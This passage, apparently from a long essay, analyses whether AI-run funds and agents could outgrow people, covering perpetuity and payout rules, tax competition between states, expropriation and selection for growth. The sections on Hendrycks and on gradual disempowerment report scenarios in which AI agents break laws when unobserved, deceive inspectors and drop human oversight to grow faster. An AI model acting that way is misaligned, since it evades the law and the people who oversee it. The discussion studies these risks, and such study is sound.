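Both funds survived for 200 years, which suggests that a written saving rule can outlast many generations of managers. But neither grew faster than the rest of the economy. Without allowing for the payments halfway through, Boston's fund grew by about 3.5% a year, while American output grew by very roughly 5% a year in money terms. The rule that tied the money to loans for apprentices also became outdated as apprenticeship declined. A fund run by AI might last as long and still shrink relative to the economy if its charter fixed its investments as well as its saving.

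The legal barrier to long-lived funds that Hanson describes is lower than it once was, because some of the old limits have disappeared. The traditional rule against perpetuities requires a future gift to take effect, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the donor made it. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, Delaware followed for most trust property other than land in 1995, and several other states now allow trusts to last for centuries or forever. In 2009, England ended the limit on how long most new private trusts can accumulate income.

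This helps wealthy families more directly than it helps AI agents. An AI system without legal personality generally can't be the beneficiary of a trust, although it could manage one for somebody's descendants. If the law let it own property, it would not need a trust, and the rule against perpetuities would not stop it from saving.

American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which limits how much they can save. A foundation that earns 7% can therefore grow by only about 2% a year without new gifts. Trammell and Patel note that foundations can largely get around the rule, and that it would matter little at the returns they expect after full automation. At a 100% return, a foundation that paid out 5% of its assets would still grow by 95% a year.

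Until 1981, the rule required a foundation to pay out all of its ordinary income if this was more than the minimum percentage. If such a rule covered every kind of return, including rising asset prices, it would hold a fund's reinvestment rate at zero, however high its returns. Foundations are subject to payout rules because they receive tax advantages as charities, so an AI fund organized as an ordinary taxpaying company would face neither version.

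Trammell and Patel consider extending a spending requirement to individuals. If the state confiscated whatever people failed to spend, the requirement would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. Zvi asks what would count as spending and expects the rule to cause enormous waste. Spending would be especially hard to define for an AI agent, which could describe buying faster chips for itself as consumption even though the chips would increase its future earnings.

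### States that reinvest more

All these measures depend on a state willing to use them. States also compete, so a tax that a country's voters can easily afford may still leave it weaker than a rival. Suppose two countries start with equal capital and both could grow at 18% a year. One takes 5% of all capital each year for its people to consume, as in the earlier example, and grows at 13%. After 50 years its economy is about 665 times its original size, but the other country's economy is 12 times as large as that.

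Capital could also leave. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. Even if she can't move existing machines, she can put all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about eight years at a 5% return, or about five months at a 100% return. The shift is faster if machines wear out quickly. Once factories no longer need skilled workers nearby, investors could build them almost anywhere, including in international waters or in space.

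Being outgrown would not matter much if the slower country could catch up later. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models when catching up becomes impossible. The model compares a leader and a follower on the quality of their AI technology, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have, and some versions add other capital. Better technology encourages wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the technology, and the income pays for more hardware. The follower can narrow the gap by imitating the leader.

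A lead lasts if reinvestment and experience add to it faster than imitation erodes it. Suppose they add 8% a year and imitation removes 5%. The lead then grows by 3% a year and doubles in 23 years. If they add only 3%, it shrinks by 2% a year and halves in about 35 years.

Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma simulated thousands of combinations of assumptions, including how quickly investment responds and how strongly hardware limits the use of AI. The two economies converged in some simulations, but in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Reinvestment and experience were sometimes enough to cause this, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. The follower could often delay or prevent it, but its efforts achieved much more while the gap was small. Intervention generally did little once self-improving AI was driving the lead.

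These results depend on the model's assumptions, some of which favour the leader. In the model, AI can replace human labour perfectly, works reliably and stays under control. If some work still needed people, the leader would run into diminishing returns as it added hardware. Sytsma also fixes each economy's saving rate in advance, so the model does not explain why one government would choose to consume less than another.

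Forethought argues that if growth keeps accelerating after AI reaches human level, the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to do so. Many countries might not try, since it would mean giving up consumption and perhaps trade for a distant advantage.

#### Autocracies and democracies

An autocracy might be more willing to try. In Forethought's podcast *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies. His essay with Patel suggests that they could if growth depends on saving, because a ruler who needs few supporters can pay out less than an elected government that has to satisfy the whole public. On Patel's podcast, Trammell also said that an AI-run political system would probably outcompete the alternatives if it became much more efficient than they are.

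But a ruler can be a bad saver. *The Personalist Penalty*, a study of political regimes and growth, finds that autocracies grow more slowly than democracies mainly when one person or a small elite holds power. Autocracies with stronger institutions grow about as fast as democracies. This result held across eight sets of output data, eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of personal rule. Low private investment and poor public goods seem to explain part of the slower growth.

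Autocracy by itself has brought no clear growth advantage in past economies. Full automation could help or hurt growth under autocracy. A ruler who owned the machines would depend less on private investors, who may stay away for fear of losing their money. But he would also depend less on a healthy and educated workforce, and that dependence has given rulers a reason to limit their own spending. A democracy could respond by investing its tax revenue in a public fund. Its growth would then suffer only to the extent that people consumed the revenue.

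### How states could keep redistributing

If all countries taxed capital at the same rate, none would lose investment to the others. Trammell and Patel call for such coordination but expect it to become harder. Countries can now pressure tax havens because the havens' economies are small. In 2010, for example, the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they failed to report American customers. With full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital could become too powerful to threaten.

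An agreement would therefore have to deal with holdouts early. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's capital refuses to join and grows 5 percentage points faster than the rest. It would take about 92 years to reach half of all capital, which leaves time for sanctions, but only 23 years if it grew 20 points faster. Trammell and Patel have some hope that AI could make agreements easier to monitor and threats of punishment more credible.

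A single state could also keep taxing if investors needed something it controlled. Land cannot move abroad, and a state with cheap energy or the only factories for an essential chip could charge for access. Trammell and Patel point out that American firms are building data centres in Gulf states because of the oil there. But the state cannot take more than the resource earns. As long as natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, taxes on them could support public services but could not by themselves prevent extreme inequality.

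A state with ten times as much capital as its nearest rival could grow 2 percentage points a year more slowly for about 115 years before the rival caught up, or 5 points more slowly for about 46 years. The lead would last longer if larger economies also earned higher returns.

### Expropriation

States can also take what an owner has accumulated. Philip IV of France owed money to the Knights Templar and had the order's French members arrested in 1307. The pope dissolved the order five years later. On Patel's podcast, Trammell preferred a broad tax to a populist seizure of one well-known company. Owners can plan around a tax at a known rate, but the threat of seizure discourages people from building the next successful company.

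Even occasional seizures of wealth can cancel a saver's advantage. A 5% chance each year of losing half its wealth lowers an owner's long-run growth by about 3.5 percentage points, more than the agents' 2.5-point lead over people. Spreading the wealth equally across ten countries only reduces the loss to about 2.6 points if the countries act independently, and does not help if they act together.

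A government may be more likely to seize an AI fund as the fund grows. Seizing a small fund raises little money and may frighten other investors, but a fund that owns a tenth of the country's wealth is a tempting source of revenue. An AI fund could be especially vulnerable if it had no votes and few human beneficiaries to defend it. It could try to reduce the risk by paying dividends to citizens or lobbying politicians, but both would use money that it could otherwise reinvest.

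Owners with enough power can also seize others' property, and a state that depends on AI systems for its police and army may be unable to stop them. Any public fund built from taxes would then face the same risk of seizure as a private fortune.

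## Whether selection for growth also selects goals

A public fund that saves for future pensions and an AI agent that only wants more machines could both reinvest everything they earn. While they do, their wealth grows equally fast, and nobody could tell from their accounts which has a further purpose. Competition can favour one over the other only if the further purpose slows growth.

### Activities that do not pay

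The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that such purposes could be enough of a competitive disadvantage to disappear. People devote much of their lives to music, jokes and friendship. Bostrom suggested that some of these activities survived because they display health and skill in ways that are hard to fake. If future minds could inspect one another's abilities directly, the displays would no longer give an advantage. In one of his scenarios, minds that work constantly and never play displace all the others. In another, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules, until nobody in the economy is conscious. He concluded that under some conditions only a worldwide policy could prevent such outcomes, by changing which activities are rewarded.

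Hendrycks (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He expects natural selection to act on AI agents as it does on living things, because companies adapt the agents to different tasks, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever sells.

Hendrycks expects agents with weak restrictions on how they pursue their goals to be among those that spread. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable. If this adds one percentage point a year to its growth and the two agents start with equal wealth, the law-abiding agent will have 37% as much as the other after a century.

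Enforcement can reverse the result. A 2% yearly chance of a fine that took half its wealth would reduce the lawbreaker's growth by about 1.4 points, more than it gained by breaking the law. The least scrupulous agents also don't always win today. In the simulated vending contest described earlier, the winner paid its customers far more in refunds than a rival that mostly ignored their requests. But an agent able to deceive inspectors would face a smaller expected fine, and Hendrycks expects successful agents to become good at deception.

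He calls these agents selfish in the sense that their behaviour spreads them at others' expense, whatever they intend. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, though it has no plan to spread its genes. An agent that squeezed its rivals for a century to fund hospitals afterwards would also count as selfish until it funded them. The argument therefore predicts how successful agents will behave more than it predicts what they ultimately want.

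### The price of spending 1%

Even a small expense becomes decisive if the competition lasts long enough. Take two agents that start with equal wealth and earn the same return. One spends 1% of its wealth each year on its goals, and the other spends nothing. After t years, the spender's wealth as a fraction of its rival's is

e<sup>−0.01t</sup>,

which is about 37% after 100 years and 0.005% after 1,000.

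| Yearly spending on goals | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of wealth | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically nothing |

As in earlier examples, the spender's wealth can still grow while its share shrinks. At a return of 5%, its wealth grows about 55-fold in a century.

### Waiting to spend

The spender could keep its share by waiting to spend. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an agent that cares about the future has a reason to acquire resources whatever its values are. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people would compete for resources first and spend them on that goal later, because otherwise a rival could take over everything else. Selection would then favour patient agents, whatever they planned to do with their resources.

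Even without a rival, an agent can spend more in total by waiting. In the example, an agent that starts with wealth of 1, earns a 5% return and spends 1% of its wealth each year will spend a total of 13 over the century and have 55 left. If it spent nothing, it would have 148 at the end. An agent that cared only about how much it eventually spent would therefore wait.

The strategy works only under four conditions.

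1. The agent plans far ahead. Animals do not work backwards from distant aims, so evolution gave them immediate desires for food and mates that led them to multiply. Christiano sees something similar in organizations, since those that value expansion for its own sake find it easier to expand. He expects this to change if machines can reason reliably from distant goals to present actions.

2. Its goals stay the same. Parents cannot choose their children's values, and a foundation's values drift towards those of the people available for it to hire. A program could copy its goals much more accurately, but small errors would still add up. If 0.1% of a lineage's wealth passed each year to copies that had lost the original goal and cared only about growth, the copies that kept it would hold 37% of the lineage's wealth after 1,000 years.

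3. Preserving the goals costs little. The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument about two civilizations that race to colonize space, one to create happy lives and the other only to expand. Their probes would need huge amounts of data for navigation and manufacturing, so instructions about what to do after the race would add almost nothing to the load. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over a journey of 10 billion light-years.

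4. The agent can expect a time when spending is safe. If it must always keep up with a rival that never spends, it will never begin, and its goals will have no effect on the world.

An agent might spend 0.1% of its wealth a year on its goals, lose 0.1% to copies with different goals and spend 0.1% guarding against further changes. It would then fall behind a rival without these losses by 0.3% a year, and after 1,000 years it would have about 5% of the rival's wealth. Shulman's tiny figure for the cost of carrying instructions is plausible, but the other losses could be far larger, and his figure excludes the cost of resisting a rival that tries to alter the instructions.

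The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Shulman's race has an end because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. An economic race could end if owners had divided all the resources and needed few of them to defend their shares. An enforceable agreement could end it sooner, though agreements among states are harder to maintain when a holdout can grow quickly. Without either, an agent that stopped building defences to pursue its goals would be taking the risk that its rivals had not stopped.

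#### Goals that cannot wait

Even when all four conditions hold, selection favors some goals over others. Somebody who wants to relieve hunger this year cannot save the money for a thousand years without abandoning that goal. An owner with an aversion to uneven consumption (θ) of 1 and a discount rate of 1% spends exactly 1% of its wealth a year under the growth formula used earlier, so it is the losing agent in the table.

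Christiano accepts this and expects preferences about one's own near future to lose influence to preferences about society over the longest timescales. Hanson, who would welcome long-term planners, expects something similar. But rules about conduct differ from goals about the distant future, because an agent that will not lie must refuse every profitable lie, whereas an agent that wants a world with less lying could lie to gain power first. Selection through waiting could therefore preserve an agent's long-term goals while removing the rules of conduct that led others to trust it with power.

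Patient agents also do not necessarily have good goals. A founder who wants distant descendants to pray to his name can be as patient as an altruist. Christiano is optimistic because he thinks people's long-term preferences resemble the moral views they state today. He guesses that a bargain among those preferences would produce a future perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped entirely by his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits that this impression comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

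If the wealth of all patient owners grows at the same rate, altruists who start with 1% of it will still have 1% when spending becomes safe. If patient AI agents acquired mistaken goals during training, selection for growth would not correct those goals. But owners who never stop wanting more have no growth advantage over others who reinvest everything, so they need not take over.

### Racing for what nobody owns

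Both arguments so far concern what agents do with wealth they already hold. Competition is harsher when agents race to claim unowned resources.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread from star to star. Each colony grows at one star and launches "seeds", small craft that try to found colonies further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so the first seed to land gets it. Colonies differ in their strategies, and their origins are far enough apart for the race to last a very long time. The strategy that survives at the frontier is therefore the one that gives a lineage the highest average speed it can sustain.

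Such a lineage uses up all its growth in travelling, for the following reason.

1. Suppose each frontier colony produced two successful new colonies on average. The lineage would have growth to spare.

2. Some of its members could launch sooner or aim further. Fewer of their seeds would survive, but those that did would pull ahead.

3. Their descendants would become the new frontier, and the same reasoning would apply to them until each colony produced only one successor on average.

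A frontier colony that launched a million seeds would therefore lose about 999,999 of them. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling. If colonists who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations.

A patient colonist that wanted something other than speed could stop racing once it had no hope of catching up, and use the resources left behind. Much might be left, because colonists in the model ignore resources that cannot support rapid growth, perhaps including most starlight. Most of the colonized region also ends up far behind the frontier, so the model predicts what colonists do at the frontier better than what they eventually do with most of space. Hanson's list of topics for later work includes slower waves with different preferences and changes in preferences behind the frontier.

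Secure property would remove much of the reason to race. Suppose two colonists can each reach an empty star system worth 100. A slow craft costs 1 and a fast one costs 40, and if both arrive together they split the system. If both go slowly, each gains 49. If only one goes fast, it gains 60 and the other loses 1. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, but when both go fast, each gains only 10. If each already owned half and could rely on a court to protect it, both would go slowly and each would keep 49.

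However, enforcement is difficult at a frontier. In a March 1998 email exchange, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that nearby colonists could punish rule-breakers. Hanson replied that effective property rights would slow colonization, so anyone who slipped ahead would move faster than the rest, and the effort needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai also argued that regions that coordinated internally would need to race only at their borders and might leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would need to build a model to find out.

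The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so go through many generations. It follows an earlier calculation that a small fraction of one solar system could supply probes for every reachable galaxy. If serving some other goal reduced a lineage's descendants by 1% at each hop, the lineage would have 63% fewer descendants after 100 hops but only 2% fewer after two. Long journeys could thus leave selection few generations in which to remove the goal.

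### When institutions lose the need for people

An economy could also stop serving human goals even if no agent values growth for its own sake. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms have to attract workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can grow without looking after people, and managers who keep people involved at a cost will lose ground to managers who don't.

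This challenges the strategy of waiting. A company could remove people from its decisions to survive, intending to restore their influence when competition eased. But by then its AI-run rivals might have changed the law and public opinion in their own favour. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to produce and select much of human culture, so what people want might have changed too. Even if an AI agent preserved its instructions perfectly, the people who gave them might no longer have the power, or even the desire, to call for the promised change. So making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough.

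Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms without estimating how fast they would work. The speed depends largely on how much human oversight slows a firm's growth. If oversight lowered annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, the firm would still be 90% as large as an unsupervised rival after a century, which leaves plenty of time for regulation. If it lowered annual growth by 5 points, the firm would be less than 1% as large.

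A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), argues that gradual scenarios assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable because AI companies still depend on chip factories, power grids and political order, all of which need people. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes or political upheaval that stop AI development, and selection with it. The interruption would have to come early, since a fully automated economy could keep growing without the people it had displaced.
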